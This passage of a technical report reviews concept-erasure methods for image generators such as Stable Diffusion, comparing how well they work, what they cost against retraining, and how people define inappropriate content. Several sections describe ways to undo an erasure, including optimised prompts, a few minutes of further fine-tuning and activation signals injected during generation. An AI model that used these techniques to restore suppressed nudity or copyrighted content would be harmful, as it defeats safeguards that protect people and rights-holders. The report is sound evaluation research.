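Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use an even smaller module, which they call SPM. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, SPM adds one term:

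$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^T x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

The product of the first vector and the input, $v_{\text{reg}}^T x$, is a single number that measures how strongly the input shows the unwanted concept. That number scales the second vector, $v_{\text{sig}}$, which is the correction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, SPM adds 2,000 parameters alongside the million existing weights.

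SPM's training target combines ESD with an anchor:

$$\text{target} = \text{anchor} - \eta \times (\text{concept} - \text{anchor})$$

Here "anchor" and "concept" stand for the original model's noise predictions for the two prompts. A second loss preserves the model's other behaviour by penalising any change in its predictions at points sampled from the whole range of text embeddings. The sampling favours points far from the erased concept.

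Because each SPM is a separate addition, users can install several at once, and a module trained on one model also works on others derived from it, such as customised versions of Stable Diffusion. Lyu and colleagues estimate that reusing modules is over 160 times faster than repeating the erasure for every model. To limit interference between modules, they scale each one by how closely the user's prompt matches its concept, using either CLIP similarity or the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. A long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh" has a CLIP similarity of only 0.46 but contains the whole name, so the Van Gogh module runs at full strength.

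This scaling prevents anyone from adding the product $v_{\text{sig}} v_{\text{reg}}^T$ to $W$ and getting an ordinary edited model. The module therefore has to stay separate, and anyone with the model's files can remove it.

SPM's restraint also seems to weaken the erasure. In *VisualErase*'s test on Van Gogh's style, a classifier recognised the style in 76% of the unedited model's images. That fell to 42% after SPM, 12% after anchor mapping and 2% after ESD. SPM left the FID on COCO captions unchanged at 14.0, while ESD raised it to 14.5.

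### Showing the model pictures

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a word such as "nudity" captures too little of what nudity looks like. Its method, Co-Erasing, first uses the original model to generate 200 images of the concept. During training, extra cross-attention layers process one of these images at a time, and the network adds their output to that of the usual text layers. The training target is still ESD's, but the image and the word now describe the concept together. The researchers remove the extra layers after training, so the finished model takes only text.

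A picture of a church may also contain trees, and training on the whole picture could erase trees too. Co-Erasing therefore uses attention between the picture and the word "church" to pick out the features that match the word, such as Gothic windows.

Li and colleagues tested these parts separately. With text alone, 20.4% of hand-written test prompts still produced nudity, as did 76.1% of prompts that an attack had optimised to bring it back. Adding unfiltered pictures cut these rates to 4.3% and 32.6%, but FID worsened from 17.3 to 23.0. Filtering the pictures cut the rates to 0.9% and 17.0% and improved FID to 18.8. Real photographs worked less well than the model's own pictures, with rates of 14.4% and 33.9%, probably because the model's own pictures show exactly the version of the concept that it has learned.

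*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that erasing a concept with reference pictures also damages unrelated things of a similar shape, such as cameras when the concept is guns. Its method, TICoE, uses a language model to write many descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". Each training step blends the embeddings of these descriptions using random positive weights that add up to one, so training covers the range between the descriptions but nothing outside it. TICoE also processes each reference picture at three scales to help separate the object from its surroundings. The paper reports better removal and less damage to other content than earlier methods, and it adds a test of whether the model can still generate things with a similar shape or setting.

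VisualErase uses pictures to specify the result as well as the concept. Its training set consists of pairs: a picture with the unwanted content and an edited copy without it. For nudity, an image editor adds clothes and leaves the rest of the scene alone. For Van Gogh, it turns the painting into a realistic image with the same layout. The noise prediction that leads from the first picture to the second is then a matter of arithmetic:

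$$\text{target} = \frac{z_t^{\text{source}} - \alpha_t z^{\text{edited}}}{\sigma_t}$$

$z_t^{\text{source}}$ is the latent of the unwanted picture with noise added, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of picture and noise at that step. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 in the source and 0.4 in the edited copy, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8, $\sigma_t$ is 0.6, and the random noise is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Predicting the actual noise, 0.5, would lead back to the original 1.0. The target is instead (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.3, which leads to the edited value of 0.4.

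Training applies this target to both the conditional and the unconditional prediction, whereas ESD leaves the unconditional one unconstrained. A further loss preserves the model's original behaviour on the edited pictures. In the Van Gogh test, the classifier recognised the style in none of VisualErase's images, with an FID of 14.7. The drawback is that someone has to make the pairs (1,000 for Van Gogh and 109 for nudity) and decide what an acceptable version of each picture looks like.

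### Editing features inside the network

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for the concept in the network's internal activity. These are additional networks that translate a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable. In the image model SDXL-Turbo, for example, suppressing a single feature removed nudity, though no single feature removed churches.

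The method compares the activity of the autoencoder's features on prompts with and without the concept, and picks the cross-attention block where the difference is clearest. It multiplies the relevant features by a negative number (−8 for nudity) and decodes the result into a corrected output for that block. Fine-tuning then trains the block to produce the corrected output without the autoencoder, while other examples preserve its behaviour on ordinary prompts. Training uses stored inputs and outputs of the block, so it avoids the repeated image generation that slows ESD.

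Xiahou's team erased nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes, and counted the images in which a classifier no longer found the concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method's success rate averaged 95.4%, compared with 73.3% for ESD and 66.2% for UCE.

The method suppresses a concept without specifying what should replace it, and some nudity prompts produced images with no person in them. Xiahou and colleagues contrast the method with others that steer towards a replacement such as "clothed".

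### How far these methods reach newer models

The VisualErase experiments, published in October 2026, still use only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiahou's team also tested SDXL, a larger successor, and SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one to four denoising steps. All three models use a U-Net, the older type of denoising network, which has separate cross-attention layers.

Even within this family, results on one model do not reliably carry over to another. ESD's success rate for churches was 60% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 2% on SDXL, and UCE's fell from 62% to 2%. On SDXL-Turbo with one step, ESD had no measurable effect. The classifier failed to find the concept in 17.2% of the images, compared with 17.8% for the unedited model. ESD trains on half-finished images from many steps, and Xiahou's team suspect that so few steps give it too little to train on. With four steps, ESD appeared to remove parachutes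 in 82.8% of images, but many of these were abstract and cartoonish, so the score partly reflected damage to the images. The new method reached 80.0% with one step, but only 45.6% for parachutes.

Transformer-based models such as Flux require larger changes. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, but Flux has no separate cross-attention layers to edit. The paper rules out another method, MACE, for autoregressive models because it depends on diffusion's denoising schedule. Researchers have instead designed new methods, such as EraseAnything++ and FlowErase for Flux-like models and Obliviate for autoregressive ones.

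## What is erased: the word, the picture or the ability

Researchers judge most erasure methods by prompting the edited model and counting how often the concept still appears. A low count can mean three different things. The model may no longer respond to the word, so that "Van Gogh" has no effect on a picture but another description of his paintings still works. It may no longer draw the concept under ordinary prompts, however users phrase them. Or it may have lost the ability to draw the concept, so that neither unusual inputs nor small changes to the weights bring it back.

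Whether the word, the picture or the ability matters most depends on who has access to the model. A company whose users can only type prompts into a website may be satisfied with a model that avoids the concept under ordinary prompts. A developer who publishes the weights needs to remove the model's ability to produce the concept, because anyone can experiment with the weights.

A workable definition of a lost ability is that images of the concept become extremely unlikely and stay that way. The definition can't require them to be strictly impossible, because generation starts from random noise, and some rare starting noise could lead to almost any picture. ESD's formula doesn't require impossibility either. In the earlier example with η = 1, a perfectly trained model would still produce the nude, only nine times less often than the landscape. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) applies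 a test based on this kind of definition to many methods and concludes that they did not truly erase their concepts.

### The Eiffel Tower, churches and *The Starry Night*

Three small experiments by Gandikota and colleagues show how much these meanings can differ. In one, they used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "Famous Tower in Paris". They then generated 100 images from prompts that used the tower's usual name. The tower appeared in 79 of the original model's images and in an average of 38 of the edited models' images.

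The edit therefore reached a name that the training had not used. Gandikota's team concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase rather than overfitting to its words. The result partly supports this, but nearly half of the towers remained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the rest of the network, which helps to draw towers, was unchanged. Phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so an edit to how the model processes one will tend to affect the others. The spread to "Eiffel Tower" is evidence about how the model processes prompts, but little evidence about whether it can still draw the tower.

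After ESD-u erased "church", more than half of the images still showed a recognisable church, but the crosses were gone. Similarly, parachutes lost their ribs in some images but were still parachutes. The edit removed a distinctive detail and left the larger object, so it did not even stop the model from drawing churches under a plain prompt.

ESD has performed better in another test. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) applied it to the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the share of recognisable churches fell from 77% to under 5%. Differences in set-up presumably explain the gap between the results, so it is risky to read too much into any single erasure score.

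The third experiment targeted a single painting, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which the model had memorised. For training, the researchers added noise to the actual painting instead of using half-finished pictures from the model. The edited model no longer reproduced *The Starry Night*, but it could still produce images in Van Gogh's style and reproduce other famous works. Erasing several paintings at once did more harm to the model's reproductions of other memorised artworks, though images that weren't art changed little.

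Machine unlearning originally meant making a model behave as if it had never trained on particular data. Erasing a picture with ESD does less than this. ESD stopped the model from reproducing *The Starry Night* but didn't remove anything the model had learned about brushwork from it. Unlearning also requires a list of the data to forget. Gandikota and colleagues point out that nobody has such a list for nudity or an artist's style, which a model may learn from a large and unknown part of its training set.

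### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) builds a general argument on this difference. Its co-authors include computer scientists and lawyers, and one of them, David Bau, also co-wrote the ESD paper. They distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in its outputs.

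Removing pictures from a model usually means deleting them from the training set and training a new model, because a trained network doesn't store a given picture in any one place from which it could be deleted. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining or approximate its result, but nearly all of them were designed for classifiers and similar models and don't transfer easily to image generators.

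Suppression includes output filters, fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights. ESD, UCE and the other methods described so far all count as suppression under this classification. They change weights that the unwanted data have already shaped, and they are not guaranteed to remove the data's influence.

Bogen and colleagues argue that a developer can't properly remove a general idea such as Spiderman by deleting training data. Deletion works on separate items, but a model learns Spiderman as a pattern across many different pictures. Someone has to decide which pictures to delete, and no rule in the training data determines where to stop. Deleting every copyrighted image of the character leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, from which a model could still learn the suit. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, or the human form would probably work,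 but the new model would also lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs in which the character appears, such as ones taken at Disney World. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable likeness.

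This example shows how hard it is to draw the boundary. The photographs did depict Mickey Mouse, so it doesn't show a model inventing the character from nothing. But a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can produce a particular number even if the developer deleted every occurrence of it. Because models generalise, removing data makes similar outputs less likely but doesn't rule them out.

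Suppression and removal can therefore each succeed where the other fails. If a law requires a company to delete somebody's photographs from its training data, merely stopping the model from drawing that person may not satisfy the law. If the complaint is about what the model draws, retraining it without the photographs may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues add that it may matter how someone exposes the unwanted content, for example whether they have to use the model in an unusual, hostile way.

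### Steering away from a concept or losing it

To find out what erasure does inside a model, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, proposed two possible mechanisms. Bayes' rule, in the form used earlier to derive ESD, makes the difference easy to state:

$$\nabla \log P(x|c) = \nabla \log P(x) + \nabla \log P(c|x)$$

The left side is the direction in which the model changes a noisy picture given the prompt $c$. It is the sum of a pull towards plausible pictures in general, $\nabla \log P(x)$, and a pull towards pictures that fit the prompt, $\nabla \log P(c|x)$.

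Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the model towards the concept. Pictures of the concept are still plausible under the model, and it may generate them if something other than the prompt steers it towards them. Destruction-based removal lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of the concept. The prompt still steers the model towards them, but the model can't generate them and produces something similar instead.

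ESD's derivation starts from a lower $P(x)$, but its training changes the model's prediction for a prompt that names the concept, so one would expect it to produce avoidance. Lu and colleagues found that it does. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating over 100,000 images. Four of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make images of the concept less likely. Task Vector fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the weights. RECE repeats a UCE-like calculation for embeddings that still produce the concept, and STEREO combines fine-tuning with a search for prompts that get around the erasure.

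The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the "input search" column, the researchers looked for an input that would bring the concept back. For the "picture completion" column, the edited model finished a picture that the original model had begun.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Input search | Picture completion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
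| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to succeed on ordinary prompts, with only small differences between them, but the differences are much larger on the other tests. UCE and gradient ascent differ by about 4 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 70 when researchers search for an input.

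A picture begun by the original model already contains some trace of the concept, such as a church, but that trace was not enough by itself for a model to finish the picture. Given the same kind of unfinished picture, the gradient-ascent model produced a recognisable concept only 3.2% of the time, against 78.0% for the unedited model. The models that did finish the picture must therefore have contributed something. The comparison is imperfect because gradient ascent also damaged the model's drawing of unrelated things, so some of its resistance may just be poor drawing.

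Another test kept the ordinary prompt and changed only the generation settings, which raised the rate for ESD-u from 1.0% to 27.7%, although this counts the best match from several attempts. No single test caught every case. For example, Task Vector resisted the input search but still filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night* when the researchers gave it the painting with a section masked.

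Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. As the erasure grew stronger, models altered with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, as one would expect if the prompt still guided them towards the original. ESD produced a more varied mixture, similar to what a model draws without a prompt. The researchers conclude that most existing methods make a model avoid a concept without removing it.

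They limit this conclusion to objects and styles, and did not test abstract ideas such as violence. They also ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style from a model should remove the related style of Edvard Munch too. No measurement can settle this, because someone has to define the limits of an ability before anyone can test whether it has gone.

### Bringing a concept back with a little more training

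Liu and Zhang tested how easily further training would undo an erasure. They erased ten ImageNet objects with ESD and, separately, with UCE, then briefly trained the edited models in two ways. At each stage, they used a classifier to measure how often the models generated the right object.

| Method | Before erasure | After erasure | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% or 47.0% |
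| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% or 58.3% |

With the more effective kind of training, the ESD models recovered fully on average. The score for French horns fell from 99.8% to zero after ESD, then rose to 100% after this training. Training took less than seven minutes on one graphics card for the cassette player, the object the researchers used to time the procedure. An automatic measure of how well images matched five painters' styles also recovered, falling from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD and rising to 0.217 after further training.

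Recovery was more uneven after UCE. Pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, fell from an original 68% and returned to only 4.5% or 29.5%, depending on the training.

Liu and Zhang take these results as evidence that the models had kept the concepts in a dormant form. But there is no comparison with a model that had never learned the objects, so it is hard to tell whether the models kept a skill or quickly relearned it.

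The cassette player is a rough substitute. The original model drew a recognisable one in only 6.75% of images, so it had little ability to begin with. After further training, the rate stayed below 10% in all four combinations of erasure and training. If a few minutes of training were enough to teach a model a new object, cassette players should have improved much more. This favours Liu and Zhang's reading, but it is only one object, and the classifier may be bad at recognising cassette players.

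Later fine-tuning can also bring back erased concepts unintentionally. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes models that, after such fine-tuning, drew an erased object when prompted for something else. In one case, a model from which cars had been erased drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. ESD, UCE and safe self-distillation each showed this problem in at least one of two tests, while three other methods appeared robust. With ESD, concepts returned more strongly when more of them had been erased at once. Developers who publish a model with erased concepts therefore have to worry about well-meaning users who customise it, as well as hostile ones.

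*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports the same pattern in language models, where brief fine-tuning restores the original behaviour after a model seems to have forgotten something.

### Testing the network's internal activity

Further training changes the weights, so it always leaves some doubt about what was there before. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by leaving the erased models' weights and prompts unchanged and adding a signal to the network's internal activity during generation. They derived the signal from the original model with sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks described earlier. For comparison, they also added random signals built from the same values.

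The audit covered six erasure methods and thirteen concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 method-concept pairs, Shi's team kept the 67 in which the original model generated the concept and the edited model mostly didn't. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of images showing it was at least 20 percentage points higher with the signal than with the random signal, and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

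By this standard they recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 pairs. The total hides a sharp divide:

| Concepts | Pairs tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Styles and copyrighted concepts | 39 | 14 |

The audit can't establish whether painters' styles and cartoon characters are really easier to erase. The main signal mostly failed to restore the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but a different kind of signal brought it back, so one failed attempt at recovery doesn't show that a style is gone.

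The figure of 40 is also somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit and counted a pair if either version recovered it. Separately, the versions recovered 22 and 37 pairs. They had also seen some test results before settling the design, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory. When they fixed the design in advance and generated new images for one pair, cats erased with UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images with the signal and in none with the random one. The difference is real but falls short of their own 20-point standard, and the exploratory test had reported 76% for the same pair.

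Detectors can also mistake part of an object for the whole object. Some "recovered" images showed cat fur but no cat. When three people judged a sample of the cat images, 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the scene that the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for the random signal.

The signal used to recover a cat comes from the original model, so it carries information about cats into the erased one. It can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model had retained. But the signal is the same at every position in the image and for every prompt, so it can't contain the outline of a particular cat. The edited network has to supply the outline, perhaps with abilities that it also uses for dogs and tigers. The audit is good evidence that the model keeps much of what it needs to draw an erased object, but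 weaker evidence that it still has a specific memory of that object.

### The claim that erasure is permanent

Gandikota and colleagues (2023) describe erasure as permanent in their abstract and write that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere in the paper they say only that it is not easy to circumvent, and they conclude that developers can safely distribute the edited weights.

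The claim was partly a comparison with filters and Safe Latent Diffusion, and that comparison still partly holds. Anyone with the code can switch those off, but an ESD model has no such switch and avoids the concept until someone works to change that. The claim is wrong about a determined person who has the weights. Liu and Zhang undid ESD in minutes, and in 2025 a group of researchers including Gandikota and Bau, two of ESD's creators, recovered concepts from it in tests without changing any weights.

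For Stable Diffusion 1.4, such a person hardly needs these techniques, because the unedited model has been free to download since 2022. Erasure offers more protection when a developer edits a model before its first release and keeps the original private. It then matters a great deal how much of the ability survives the edit.

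## What erasure costs compared with retraining

Erasure often leaves much of a concept behind, so the main argument for it is that it takes less computation than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues call retraining prohibitive for large models and compare their own quick edit with a training run of 150,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). They give this figure for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, but they cite the model card for version 1.4. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists 150,000 hours for "Stable Diffusion v1", while Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000, a third more than Gandikota and colleagues state.

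### Training examples and GPU-hours

The model cards also give enough detail to count training examples. Stable Diffusion 1.4 went through 1,171,000 training steps, including 946,000 inherited from versions 1.1 and 1.2. Each step used 2,048 captioned images, so training processed about 2.4 billion examples, counting repeats. ESD makes 1,000 updates, each on one partly generated image, so training the model took about 2.4 million times as many examples as erasing a concept from it. Version 2 went through 1.4 million steps of the same size, using about 2.9 million times as many examples as ESD.

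Comparing the number of training examples exaggerates the difference, because ESD has to generate its own examples. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole procedure took 3,720 seconds, just over an hour, on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That is 3.7 seconds per example, compared with about 0.23 GPU-seconds in the training of Stable Diffusion 1. Training Stable Diffusion took about 145,000 times as many GPU-hours as ESD for version 1 and 194,000 times as many for version 2. These ratios would be larger on equal hardware, because the training runs used A100s, which are faster data-centre processors.

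Xiahou and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $4 an hour. At that rate, training version 1 cost $600,000 and version 2 $800,000, while an ESD edit costs about $4.

### Edits that take seconds or minutes

Other methods take even less time. Gong's team timed four of them on the same RTX 3090. They also ran each edited model on the I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts in the images. The unedited model's images contained 646.

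| Method | Time per edit | Share of network changed | Exposed body parts on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.2 s | 2.2% | 186 |
| RECE | 3.4 s | 2.2% | 66 |
| Anchor mapping | 1,400 s | 100% | 95 |
| ESD-u | 3,720 s | 94.7% | 121 |

RECE, Gong's own method, was about a thousand times faster than ESD-u and left about half as much nudity. But RECE did worse than ESD-u in Lu and colleagues' input search, so someone who plans to publish the weights may have good reason to spend the extra hour on ESD-u.

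A realistic definition of unwanted content may include many concepts. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) erased 64 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four words for sexual content. They used one A800, another data-centre processor. Their method, SuPLoRA, groups related concepts, such as "macaw" and "bald eagle", trains one small module per group instead of one per concept, and then merges the modules into a single set of weights.

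| Method | Time for 64 concepts | Storage | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 2,166 min | 3,379 MB | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| UCE | 218 min | 3,379 MB | 7.8% | 47.9% |
| SPM (adapters) | 20 min | 218 MB | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| SuPLoRA | 18 min | 154 MB | 4.2% | 65.0% |

ESD-u took 36 hours, and afterwards the model could no longer draw most of the objects it was supposed to keep. The adapters were fast but hardly erased the target objects. SuPLoRA was the only fast method of the four that both erased the target objects and preserved the others reasonably well.

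Published times may not be comparable. UCE took 218 minutes here, or 3.4 minutes per concept, compared with 1.2 seconds in Gong's test. Hardware can't explain a difference that large, so the two measurements probably include different preparatory work.

The sparse-autoencoder method from Xiahou's team takes 670 seconds per concept on an A800, or under three minutes with mixed precision, which does some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. These figures don't include the search for good settings or the training of the autoencoders, which the researchers took from earlier work. They chose the correction strength by trial, and it varied widely between models. For parachutes they used −5 on SDXL-Turbo and −120 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A developer who tries ten settings has to run the edit ten times, and generate and check images each time.

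Steering the model during generation avoids the cost of an edit but makes every image more expensive. Xiahou's team measured three such methods on SDXL-Turbo, which added between 14% and 126% to the generation time. At $4 an hour, the extra time costs between $110 and $960 per million images. Even compared with the cheapest of the three, a $4 edit would pay for itself within about 40,000 images.

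### Whether retraining is still prohibitive

Most developers still can't afford to retrain a large model to remove one unwanted concept. Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly cost around $10 million to train, and few companies would spend that again to remove one artist's style. Bogen and colleagues describe retraining today's enormous models as often prohibitively expensive.

The argument is much weaker for small models. A model that needed a thousandth of the computation used to train Stable Diffusion 1 would take 150 GPU-hours, or $600 at the same price. An hour of ESD would still cost less than 1% of that, but a university group could afford to retrain the model, and might prefer to if it wanted the data gone.

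A company that is about to train a new model anyway can filter the data first, and the only extra work is running a classifier over the images. The ratio of 145,000 to 1 applies to problems that developers discover after training, or to definitions they didn't think of beforehand.

Retraining takes less compute if it starts from an earlier version of the model and repeats only the last stage on filtered data. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, that stage was 225,000 steps, about a fifth of the total. But the earlier version had already trained on the unfiltered data, so this approach loses the main advantage of retraining, which is that the model never trains on the images the filter removes.

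### What the extra computation buys

Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning, as Bogen and colleagues explain, because a model trained from scratch without certain images cannot have learned anything from them, a guarantee that erasure does not provide.

The assurance matters most when people object to the use of the data itself, as with illegal training material or deletion requests. Bogen and colleagues say that removing illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, may be necessary but still not sufficient. Thousands of people might request deletion, and even if a company collected the requests and retrained periodically, it might still have to retrain many times.

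Retraining guarantees much less about what the model draws, for two reasons. First, somebody has to find the unwanted images before they can be removed. For Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI used a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe, and set the cut-off at 0.1, which it describes as conservative. Any explicit image that scored below the cut-off stayed in the training data. Second, models generalise beyond their training images.

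Version 2.0 only roughly halved the number of nude images. Its successor, 2.1, used a less strict filter, and Gong's team counted 485 exposed body parts in its images, only 25% fewer than in version 1.4's. RECE, by comparison, removed 90% in 3.4 seconds. The two generations of models also differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so the filter's own effect is uncertain. Isolating it would take two training runs that differ only in the filter, at roughly $800,000 each, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that the expense of training makes such effects hard to establish.

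Filtering, like erasure, can do unintended damage. Gandikota and colleagues cite user reports that removing explicit images and other subjects may have made version 2.0's pictures worse. Retraining also builds a definition of unwanted content into the model, as erasure does. In version 2.0, that definition is whatever the classifier scored above 0.1.

### The cost of serving many definitions

Considering only the cost of computation, erasure makes it practical to offer many versions of a model, each for a different definition of inappropriate content, while retraining does not. Training Stable Diffusion 1 ten times, once for each of ten definitions, would cost about $6 million. Using ESD to erase one concept from each of ten copies would cost about $40. Erasing a list of 64 concepts from each copy would take about 360 GPU-hours in total, or $1,400.

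The company then has ten models to maintain. At the size Tu and colleagues report, ten edited copies of the denoising network take up 34 GB, which is easy to store. After a UCE edit, the company could store just the 2.2% of the network that changed, about 75 MB per version.

Testing requires more resources than storage. Even SDXL-Turbo, a fast model, takes 0.68 seconds to generate an image on an A800, so generating one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts takes 54 minutes. The usual check on ordinary pictures uses 30,000 captions and takes almost six hours. Generating the images to test one version therefore takes several times as much computing time as the ESD edit and thousands of times as much as the UCE edit, not counting the time to review them.

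Developers have to repeat all this work for each new base model. An edit to one model's weights doesn't fit a model with a different architecture, and the methods and settings may not work on the new model either, as the results for SDXL-Turbo show. A company with ten definitions has to make, tune and test ten new edits whenever it upgrades.

Ten is also a small number if users can choose what to erase. If each user can keep or erase each of n concepts, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. The seven categories of I2P give 128, and twenty concepts give 1,048,576. Storing a separate network for every combination of twenty concepts would take about 3.5 million GB.

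Stackable modules avoid this growth because the company needs one module per concept instead of one model per combination. An SPM adapter takes up about 3.4 MB according to Tu and colleagues, so twenty take up 68 MB. Tu and colleagues object that storage for separate modules grows linearly with the number of concepts and becomes impractical when there are many. But a thousand of these adapters would take up about as much space as one copy of the network, so their poor erasure of objects in the same test is a more serious problem than storage.

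If a UCE edit really takes about a second per concept, a company could store only the original model and erase each user's combination of concepts on request.

Both approaches still require testing the combinations, since edits that work separately may interfere with each other. Xiahou's team tested combinations using their own method. Nudity and Van Gogh's style involve different blocks of the network, so the team could put the two separately edited blocks into one model without further training. Both concepts stayed erased in over 90% of images, but image quality fell, with FID rising from 90 to 106 on the nudity test and from 77 to 86 on the Van Gogh test. Churches and parachutes involve the same block, so the team had to erase one after the other, and the success rate for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

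## What people mean by inappropriate, and how far they disagree

A developer can feasibly make ten versions of a model, one for each of ten definitions of inappropriate content. The need for separate versions depends on how much people's definitions differ.

### A definition that depends on the viewer

The definition behind I2P comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which lists questions for the makers of a dataset to answer when they release it. One question is whether the dataset contains anything that, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". If it does, the makers should explain why. A sample answer for a set of film reviews is that a few may contain mildly offensive language.

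A question like this doesn't need a sharp boundary, because a person answers it and gives reasons. Schramowski and colleagues used the same words to define a class of images, which does need one. The wording doesn't specify which viewers have to be affected, and "might" leaves open how many. Spiders make some people anxious, so the Q16 detector arguably applied the definition correctly when it flagged pictures of them. Almost any picture qualifies if one anxious viewer is enough, but requiring most viewers to object would exclude pictures that insult only a small minority.

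Schramowski's team acknowledge that inappropriateness depends on context, culture and the individual, and that it changes over time. To make it measurable, they counted only images showing tangible acts in I2P's seven categories. They also warn that a model's learned concept of inappropriateness may reflect the social groups represented in its training data. ESD inherits that concept from the model it edits.

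### Inappropriate, illegal, harmful and against the rules

An image can be inappropriate to some viewers without being illegal, harmful or against a service's rules.

Whether an image is illegal depends on the country. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, give the example of Holocaust denial. Many platforms have promised to remove it, but only some countries, including Germany and Austria, require them to. I2P's "illegal activity" category instead covers pictures of crimes such as vandalism, and the pictures themselves are usually legal to draw.

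Harm is damage to somebody, not necessarily the viewer. A convincing fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe may ruin the politician without upsetting anyone who sees it. A picture can also disgust a viewer without doing lasting damage.

Platforms' rules reflect their business interests as well as their ethics. Platforms ban commercial spam, which is often legal, partly because it drives users away. Their rules can also prohibit images many people would defend. Facebook's moderators once removed a Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam for child nudity.

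Courts decide what is illegal in their country, and companies set their own rules. No one has the authority to decide what people find offensive, so researchers have to ask people.

### How far individuals disagree

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model made from it. The prompts included "muslim drinking" and "Police brutality". The raters came about evenly from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 pairs and scored, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The dataset, DIVE, has about 32 ratings per pair.

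Agreement between raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Some of this disagreement followed group lines. If one picks a woman and a man at random, the woman gave the higher harm score with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater the figure was 0.57 in favour of the Black rater, and for the youngest and oldest generations it was 0.503, which is practically no difference. An earlier paper on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), lists the average scores, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe):

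| Raters | "How harmful to you?" | "How harmful to others?" |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
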